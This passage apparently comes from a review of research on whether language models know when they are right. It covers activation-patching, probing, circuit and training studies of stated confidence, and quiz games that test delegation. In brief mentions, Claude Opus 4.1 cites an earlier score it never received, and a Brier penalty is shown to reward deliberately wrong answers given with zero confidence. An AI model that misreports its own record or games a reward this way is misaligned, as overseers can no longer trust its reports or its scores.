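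In the patching test, replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

The activations at the line break might represent the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers moved these activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence answer. Swaps between answers with similar confidence caused much smaller shifts, so the activations carried at least some information about confidence.

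The researchers used attention blocking to test how the information reaches the final colon. When they stopped the colon from attending to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control that blocked the token after the line break. This is good evidence that the model doesn't compute confidence at the colon directly from the question and answer. But blocking the colon's attention to the line break also had no effect. The information could have passed through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon.

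The researchers therefore used a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the final colon's access to the line break changed up to about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect peaked about eight layers earlier.

The route through the line break exists, but most ratings stayed the same when it was removed. A test with the longer prompt gives a better estimate of how much the route contributes. In that test, 70% of ratings changed when no later token could attend to the answer, and 40% changed when only the line break could. The line break can therefore pass on a good part of the information used for the rating, but much of the rest may come from tokens in the instructions, which the model processes after the request has begun. Kumaran and colleagues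 call cached retrieval the dominant route, though not the only one. These figures are clearer evidence that it is substantial than that it is dominant.

### What the signal contains

Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence beyond the 10% that token probabilities explained. (The study's higher figure for the line break, about 75%, comes from an analysis that tuned the probe's settings, which probably accounts for the gap.)

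Random error in Gemma's stated confidence can't explain why it correlated with token probabilities at only 0.32. Gemma rated the same answers in two separate runs, and the ratings correlated at 0.63. If 0.63 is the reliability of its stated confidence, a noisy report of token probabilities should correlate with them at up to √0.63, or about 0.79. Random error could have explained such a low correlation in the less consistent Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested.

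The extra information did not make stated confidence more accurate. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Much of what goes into stated confidence besides these log-probabilities has little to do with whether the answer is right.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results as support for a second-order account. Their evidence comes partly from activations at the colon just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. These activations predicted stated confidence only weakly, and altering them did not change it. This counts strongly against the simplest first-order account, in which the rating is a readout of the probabilities used to select the answer.

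The intervention at the colon is weaker evidence against other first-order accounts. The model predicts only the first token of the answer at the colon, and the answer was already in the prompt, so no change there could have altered it. A signal that influences both the answer and the confidence might be elsewhere. Kumaran and colleagues mention earlier research showing that models gather facts about a subject at the last token of its name, well before the answer begins.

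### How far the result generalises

The researchers also found the main pattern, in which the line break matters and the next token doesn't, when Gemma gave numbers from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, though steering had a weaker effect.

The results were more mixed for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping activations at the line break worked, but replacing them with an average had no effect. Probes showed that information about confidence built up over the written reasoning. There was about as much of it at the last reasoning token as at the line break, so the model could probably get it from either place. Magistral also chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which leaves little variation to study.

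The interventions kept the activations within their normal range, so the effects are unlikely to come from general damage to the model. However, the experiments did not test small changes in wording, or prompts that tell the model to answer confidently or cautiously.

### Would the same evaluation run on someone else's answer?

A transformer reaches the same state whether it has just written an answer or received it as input, so its evaluation at the line break should be the same if a person had written those words. The prompt described the answer as one "you previously provided", but that wording could accompany any answer.

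The follow-up study of error detection comes close to a direct test. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions: a plausible one, an easy one that anyone with basic knowledge should reject, and one from an unrelated subject. They showed Gemma these answers and its own, all labelled "The candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the easy ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Its average confidence was 31% for the plausible answers, 12% for the easy ones and 6% for the unrelated ones.

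A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted its verdicts on the easy wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84, so the same internal signal seems to be at work whoever wrote the answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this signal to recognition rather than recall. Someone who can't remember a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The comparison fits their data well, but people can recognise a wrong name whoever suggests it, so on this evidence the signal is knowledge about the answer.

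It could still be partly about the model, because Gemma evaluates answers using what it has learned. If so, Gemma's activations should predict its successes better than another model's activations do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this for confidence before answering. They trained probes on activations from the end of the question to predict which questions Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would answer correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations and others used a different model's.

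On complete test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's, which agrees with *Generalized Correctness Models*. But the models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of the other's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations were better by about 5% for factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but had no advantage for mathematics.

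This comparison may exaggerate the gap. A probe on another model's activations learns partly from signs that the other model will succeed, and on these questions those signs always favor the wrong prediction. But that could only happen if each model's activations carried information specific to that model. The study is therefore evidence for a small amount of privileged information about factual recall, similar in size to the six-point differences that Kadavath and colleagues found. It doesn't show that this information affects the stated confidence.

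### Detecting and correcting errors

When Gemma judged its own answers in the error study, its activations at the line break before the request for a verdict predicted that verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers only, the AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for stated confidence and token probabilities combined. Gemma's stated confidence therefore reflects only part of the evaluation in its activations.

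The activations also had a causal role. When Kumaran and colleagues damaged the answer's tokens, $d'$ for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. But replacing those activations with an average, with everything else intact, had almost no effect, because the last token of the answer carries the same information. At layer 27, removing the last token alone left $d'$ at 0.82, and removing both the last token and the line break left it at 0.31. These experiments can't fully separate the evaluation from the answer, since damaging the last token also damages part of what the model is evaluating.

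When allowed to answer again, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. About a third of the new answers were correct. Stated confidence did not predict which changes would produce a correct answer (AUROC 0.524), but the line break predicted this slightly better than chance (0.614). This result is closer to self-knowledge than the others, because whether Gemma can find a better answer depends on what it has learned and not only on its first answer. But the effect is small and comes from 856 cases.

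The same kind of probe reached 0.862 on a task where Gemma classified whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither ("neutral"). That analysis covered only pairs whose correct label was "neutral". A correction succeeded if Gemma's next answer was "neutral", so the probe only had to predict Gemma's next label.

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the signal measures more than how well Gemma knows the subject. They estimated P(IK) for each question from 20 sampled answers and trained a second probe to predict it. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.007 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude. Stronger evidence is that the line break still improved predictions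 when P(IK) was already available, raising the AUROC for a correct second answer from 0.915 to 0.934.

The signal at the line break correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "correct" over "incorrect" in its verdict, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, activations after the answer varied mainly with whether the model would later stand by that answer or decline to give it, while correctness lay along a roughly perpendicular direction. Kumaran therefore describes stated confidence as a readout of the model's readiness to commit to an answer. This readiness is a real internal state, but users want the number to estimate correctness, as the earlier phrase "answer-quality evaluation" suggested it did.

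A signal of this kind might also influence when reasoning models abandon an answer and try again. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a confidence pattern to the activations at the end of a proposed answer changed backtracking more reliably than editing how confident the written reasoning sounded.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

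A model's stated confidence can be poor even when its activations contain good information about its accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) suggest that this is because the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its accuracy. In a separate prompt, they asked it to rate, without attempting an answer, its chance of answering correctly.

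In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one probe predicted accuracy from the activations before the answer, and its predictions correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. Another probe predicted the stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The same information may be available along several directions, so Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance.

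The separation is partly expected, because a probe trained on the stated numbers and one trained on accuracy will find different directions if the numbers hardly vary with accuracy. The degree of separation also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar compared average activations for high and low values instead of training probes, the two directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26.

When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, this similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any solution, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. The request for a solution may have caused it, or the different wording of the prompt.

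Miao and Ungar changed the model's stated confidence with a steering pattern built from prompts that told it how confident to be. Notes in the prompts ranged from "extremely uncertain" to encouragement to trust the model's own reasoning. On mathematics problems, the pattern lowered Llama's average stated confidence from 45.3% to 18.2% or raised it to 85.8%, depending on the pattern's strength. Patterns from the base models also worked on the versions trained to follow instructions, though to different degrees.

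They then used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, and chose the steering strength that should make the model state that number. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) draws the same conclusion from their work and that of Kumaran and colleagues, and reports a similar gap in the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. That model gave nearly the highest possible confidence to 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes on its activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837.

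"Readout failure" is a fair description if it means that useful information is present in the model but missing from the stated number. It goes too far if it implies that the model has an assessment of itself but fails to report it. In Miao and Ungar's method, a probe they trained on marked answers makes the assessment, and they link it to the stated number themselves. The probe's only input is also the question. Ashuach and colleagues, who tested versions of two of the same models, found that on mathematics another model's activations predict a model's success as well as its own do. Much of the "internal estimate" in Miao and Ungar's experiment could therefore measure how hard the problem is.

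### A circuit that inflates confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for circuits that push a model's stated confidence too high. A circuit is a group of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. The study tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced its answer with the correct one. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones before and after the change. They kept the cases where this preference dropped sharply and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the drop. In Qwen, 3,000 of 527,743 connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers across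 the two models and two of the datasets.

Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. Replacing the activations of the ten most important components in Llama with averages reduced its ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018. A gentler intervention, which subtracted part of the overconfidence pattern, gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The stronger intervention probably removed useful differences in confidence between right and wrong answers along with the excess confidence. A standard rescaling of the stated confidence, fitted to answers marked right or wrong, reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing the model's internals, so the circuit is mainly useful for explaining the overconfidence.

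The circuit seems to respond to something other than whether an answer is correct. In one example, Qwen had wrongly given a man's occupation as "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", and also with "political leader", the wrong answer "priest", and "board game". Across many such cases, all four kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the study's scale.

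This may partly reflect how the researchers chose their cases. They began with answers that had unusually high confidence and kept those where a replacement lowered it, so other replacements would tend to lower it too. For some other questions, supplying the correct answer raised the model's confidence. The researchers ran the same search on those cases and found a circuit that shared none of its ten most important components with the first. The models' confidence can therefore depend on whether an answer is correct, even if the first circuit is mostly insensitive to this.

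The study also found that the overconfidence circuit in Qwen shares only about three of its ten most important components with the circuit that retrieves the answer. Ji-An and colleagues had asked for evidence that could separate the process that produces an answer from one that monitors it, and confidence here does depend on largely different parts of the network. But those parts raise the stated confidence in the model's answer whether or not it is right, so finding a separate mechanism for confidence is not enough to show that it monitors anything.

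## Training models to state their confidence better

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. This usually works on questions like those in the training set, but the model could have learned several different things. If it was always too confident, it may have learned only to state lower numbers, which improves calibration but not discrimination. The model may instead have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which an outsider could also learn from its record of right and wrong answers. Or it may have learned to report an internal signal that its stated confidence had not reflected before. Only this last possibility would involve self-knowledge, and researchers usually look for it by testing the trained model on unfamiliar kinds of question.

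### GPT-3 and arithmetic

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to give a confidence, such as "61%", after each answer. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses there are very different from people's, so imitating human confidence would not help.

The training set had about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction, with GPT-3's answers. The target confidence for each question was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type, such as additions with a certain number of digits. If GPT-3 got 44% of a type right, the target was 44% for every question of that type, including those it had answered correctly. A model could therefore match the targets perfectly by recognising the type of question, without any information about its answer to that particular question.

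Lin and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These are the Brier scores:

| | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Answer probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| P(True) after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
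| One fixed number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence did best by far on the questions with several right answers. On multiplication and division, it did no better than a fixed number and worse than the answer probability of the model before it was trained to state its confidence. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence was much better calibrated on questions like those in training.

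In another version, GPT-3 learned to express confidence with five words instead of percentages. Meaningless labels ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom") worked slightly better than words running from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 can't have learned from people that "tom" expresses a level of confidence, so this result counts against imitation as an explanation.

Estimating difficulty is harder to rule out. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-3's accuracy from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3's five labels did about the same as the classifier on the questions with several right answers (Brier scores of 0.290 and 0.297) and clearly better on multiplication and division (0.127 and 0.177). But the classifier had seen no multiplication in training, so it could not learn that multiplying is harder than adding. GPT-3 could have learned this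 from ordinary text about arithmetic, without any access to its own states.

### Ratings and comparisons

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, set a target confidence for each question. They sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini to measure its consistency, then used the model's accuracy at that level of consistency as the target, with a little random noise added. For example, if the model was right on only 35% of the questions where eight of its ten answers agreed, the target for those questions was about 35%.

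After the model was trained on arithmetic problems, its ECE on new arithmetic problems fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while its accuracy hardly changed. The ECE before training was so high partly because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which made the test harder.

They also trained the model on a comparison task, in which it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The target was the question with the higher consistency. They then took models trained on ratings, comparisons or both and tested them in three new fields. The table gives the AUROC for ratings and, for comparisons, the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with the higher consistency.

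| | Before | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Ratings: medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Ratings: law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparisons: misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons: medicine | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Comparisons: law | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

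Each kind of training helped with its own task in new fields, but not with the other task. The gain in law, from 0.58 to 0.63, was not statistically significant. Calibration carried over less well than discrimination. After training on ratings, ECE fell in medicine and law but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on the questions about misconceptions.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines rather than two ways of expressing one signal. That conclusion may be too strong, because the tasks also differ in timing. The model rated its confidence after answering, but chose between questions before answering either. It could have a single signal and still need practice reporting it in each format. Training on both tasks also improved ratings more than training on ratings alone, which suggests that the tasks have something in common, although joint training also gave the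 model more examples. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same benefit from joint training for ratings but not for comparisons.

### A reward for stating the true probability

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a target confidence for each answer, only a score. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* gives a model one point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

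$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The penalty is then $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so on average it is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. The model therefore minimises its average penalty by stating the true probability. If $p$ is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A penalty equal to the plain distance between $q$ and $z$ is not proper. It averages 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

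With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The point for a right answer removes this incentive. A model that states its true probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules would leave the incentive in place even with that point. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and could do better by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0.

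The researchers used the Brier penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer. They compared this model with one trained only to answer correctly. Accuracy was similar (62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without), but the model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50. On six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46, and its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.50. It kept almost all of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones on these new questions but lost much of its calibration.

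The reward favours an accurate probability however the model arrives at it. A model could earn it by monitoring its own reasoning, or by noticing that a necessary paragraph is missing, which any reader could do. The researchers also trained a separate classifier to judge the problems and the solutions written by the model trained only on correctness. Its AUROC was 0.66 on the training task, close to the 0.69 for stated confidence, but only 0.58 on the other question sets. That gap may not reflect self-knowledge, because the model trained with the Brier penalty also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, and the classifier did not. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the classifier had a higher AUROC on mathematics than stated confidence did (0.78 against 0.67).

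### Training without low numbers

Cacioli preregistered a training plan for Gemma 3 4B, with rules for when to stop. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target confidence for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right.

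The training failed. On new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the plan's conditions for stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence targets, and the model learned to state about 95% confidence regardless of the question.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which was not in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the link between targets and questions. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups but not to state accurate probabilities. This reflects the training data, in which 85% of the questions had a target of exactly 5%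 or 95%.

Cacioli describes the result as passing on about three quarters of the information in ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But the 0.999 comes from counting right answers, which requires the answer key, so it doesn't show how much could be learned from the model's consistency alone. On multiple-choice exam questions, which were not in the training set, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The successful version was also a single unplanned run on a small model, and its trivia accuracy was still 7.5 points below the original's.

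Reinforcement learning can run into a similar shortage of low numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of their answers came with a confidence below 50%. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the replies it happens to produce. If it states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the pressure on its preference for that number is

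$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers it states.

For example, suppose a model answers a hard question correctly half the time, and it states 95% confidence in 99 replies out of 100 and 50% in the other. The average Brier penalty is about 0.45 for stating 95% and 0.25 for stating 50%. The pressure towards 50% is the product of the two frequencies and the difference in penalty, 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.20, or about 0.002. If the model stated each number half the time, the pressure would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.05, about 25 times as strong. A model that rarely states the right number therefore learns only very slowly to state it more often.

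When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. They conclude that the model only moved its confidence among a few common values. In the final tests, however, its average AUROC on mathematics was 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the original model. Its confidence still didn't reflect difficulty well. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

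Their remedy is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of examples for each target confidence. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the score for the particular answer, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. The model learns to state its confidence from both right and wrong answers, but it learns reasoning only from right ones.

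| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: AUROC / ECE | Other subjects: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.719 / 0.344 | 0.657 / 0.469 |
| Supervised training only | 0.799 / 0.142 | 0.612 / 0.255 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.824 / 0.145 | 0.694 / 0.312 |
| Both | 0.863 / 0.086 | 0.713 / 0.182 |

In subjects outside the training data, supervised training alone lowered the model's stated confidence and nearly halved ECE. It also slightly lowered AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

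### Does stated confidence depend on the answer?

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) suggest that models are overconfident because their stated confidence hardly depends on the answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible confidence ratings. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. Most values were close to 0, but a minority were large. When they replaced the answer with blank padding, the untrained models they tested still gave high ratings.

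This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 27B gathers its confidence from the answer's tokens, but the models differ. Before training, the stated confidence of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.527 on trivia, compared with 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B. A rating that is nearly always high can't depend much on the answer's tokens or anything else. The two groups also removed the answer differently, one by inserting padding and the other by replacing activations with averages. And a model can gather information from its answer without using it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang found something similar, with models giving reference answers only slightly more confidence than plausible wrong ones.

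Seo and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers to the same trivia question, one right and one wrong. The training pushes the two sets of confidence ratings apart, favours higher confidence in the right answer, and moves their averages towards a sum of 1. It raised Gemma 2's AUROC from 0.527 to 0.774 on trivia, from 0.501 to 0.659 on exam questions and from 0.509 to 0.578 on logic questions. After training, replacing the answer with padding sharply lowered the models' confidence.

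Stated confidence does depend more strongly on the answer, but strengthening that dependence may not be the only way to reduce overconfidence. ConfTuner, a rival method that trains stated confidence with a form of the Brier score, gave Gemma 2 a higher AUROC on all three sets (0.827, 0.757 and 0.714).

The choice of pairs also limits what the training can show about self-knowledge. The right answer always came from picking the model's most probable token at each step, and the wrong one came from random sampling. The model could learn to tell them apart by recognising right answers, whoever wrote them. It could also learn to give high confidence to the answer it finds most probable, which would not help when that answer is wrong.

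### What carries over to new questions

If a model has learned a rule such as "long multiplications are hard", the rule should fail on questions about medicine. But its confidence should stay informative there if it has learned to report an internal signal that exists for every subject. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by testing which of two quantities a trained model's confidence follows.

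They used multiple-choice questions that models answer without written reasoning. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are over the $M$ options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A model that reported its consistency would be very sure of this wrong answer.

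Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering. They read the predictions from an added output, not from a number in the text, so their results concern what models can learn to report rather than ordinary stated confidence. On new topics, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated without this training.

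On arithmetic, where the new topics closely resembled the old ones, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical questions, its confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was badly overconfident on medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance. Across the models, confidence began to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. Confidence began to follow accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training data.

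This suggests that information about how consistently the model gives an answer transfers, but knowledge of which consistent answers are wrong does not. Reporting consistency would then show the same limited self-knowledge as reading confidence off the signal used to choose the answer.

Transfer alone doesn't prove that a model uses an internal signal, because some rules about difficulty also apply across subjects. For example, obscure names make questions harder in both medicine and history. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* addresses this problem by teaching a model made-up facts, then training it on ordinary trivia to say whether it knows an answer. The model became better at judging which of the made-up facts it knew, though it had never been trained to judge this. How well known a subject is can't explain the improvement, because the facts were invented, but the model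 may still have recognised wording from the texts that taught it the facts.

A stronger test would train a second model to predict when the first answers correctly, then check whether its predictions transfer to new subjects as well as the first model's own. If they did, the transfer would not depend on privileged access. *Generalized Correctness Models* found no advantage for models predicting their own correctness, which suggests the same conclusion. But its main comparison used a single collection of exam questions, so it doesn't show whether a model's predictions about itself would transfer better than another model's predictions about it.

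## Tests that do not rely on a stated confidence

Confidence can show in what someone does as well as in the number they give. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys more often skipped a choice and took a guaranteed drink when they were likely to choose wrongly. Researchers have given language models similar options, such as answering a question or handing it to someone else. A model can't pass these tests by always writing "95%". It could still choose based on how hard each question looks, so other researchers test whether a model has any information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

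### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models play a quiz with a teammate. For each question, the model either answered or delegated to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. The prompt began with 50 earlier questions and showed which ones the teammate got right, so the model could judge how good the teammate was.

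Suppose that the model and the teammate would each get half of 100 questions right, and that the teammate's successes are unrelated to the model's. If the model delegates at random, the team gets 50 right. If it keeps exactly the 50 questions it can answer, the teammate gets 25 of the other 50 right, and the team gets 75.

Ackerman tested 17 models released since early 2024, including GPT-5 without reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1. He used 447 science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. In a baseline test with no teammate, he recorded which questions each model got right. For models that return token probabilities, he also recorded the entropy of their multiple-choice answers. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over several options.

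The score is the correlation between a model's decision to answer and its success on the same question in the baseline test, after removing what visible signs of difficulty can explain. With one such sign $k$, the decision $d$ and the baseline result $z$, the formula for this partial correlation is

$$r_{dz\cdot k} = \frac{r_{dz}-r_{dk}\,r_{zk}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dk}^2)(1-r_{zk}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a model's decisions correlate with success at 0.3. If how easy the question looks correlates with those decisions at 0.5 and with success at 0.4, the partial correlation between decisions and success, controlling for apparent ease, is only 0.13. Ackerman controlled for several signs of difficulty at once: the subject, human difficulty ratings, the type of answer, the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models with token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's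 own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

The highest partial correlation for any model on any set of questions was 0.3, and few models had a clearly positive one on all four sets. In the invented quiz, a correlation of 0.3 would mean the model kept 65% of the questions it could answer and 35% of those it couldn't, raising the team's total from 50 to 57.5.

This measure may be too strict, because a model can act sensibly on its uncertainty and still score poorly if that uncertainty does not predict its errors well. In the baseline test, the probability of the chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. When Ackerman replaced baseline success with baseline entropy, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. By both measures, newer models generally did better than older ones.

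Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had got everything right. The models' state may also have changed between the two tests, since nearly 30% of the answers they gave in the game differed from their baseline answers. When Claude Opus 4.1 was free to explain its choices, it put its own earlier score at 11 out of 50 in one reply and 32 out of 50 in others, though it had received no such score.

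The visible signs of difficulty often predicted which questions a model delegated just as well as its own record did, and they sometimes misled the model. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on these in the baseline test.

Ackerman also asked the models to state their chance of getting each question right. In most cases, these ratings followed the visible signs of difficulty more closely than the delegation decisions did, and the baseline entropy less closely. The delegation decisions therefore seem to have reflected the models' own uncertainty slightly more than the ratings did. But no list of visible signs is complete, so a stricter control would test whether another model's entropy predicts the decisions equally well.

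### The Second Chance Game

In Ackerman's other game, the model sees a question from the baseline test with the model's earlier answer blanked out. The prompt states that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and tells the model to choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

Models change some answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which the earlier response was "lost in transmission" and the model simply had to choose again. If the model changes a share $g$ of its answers in the game and a share $n$ in the neutral version, its score is

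$$\frac{g-n}{1-n}.$$

A model that changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version scores 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. On questions with four options, a model picking at random would change 75% of its answers, and every model tested stayed well below that.

A model could raise its score without anticipating its answer by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for these strategies in 12 models that return token probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of the strategies could explain. When these three models changed an answer, they tended to switch to their original second choice.

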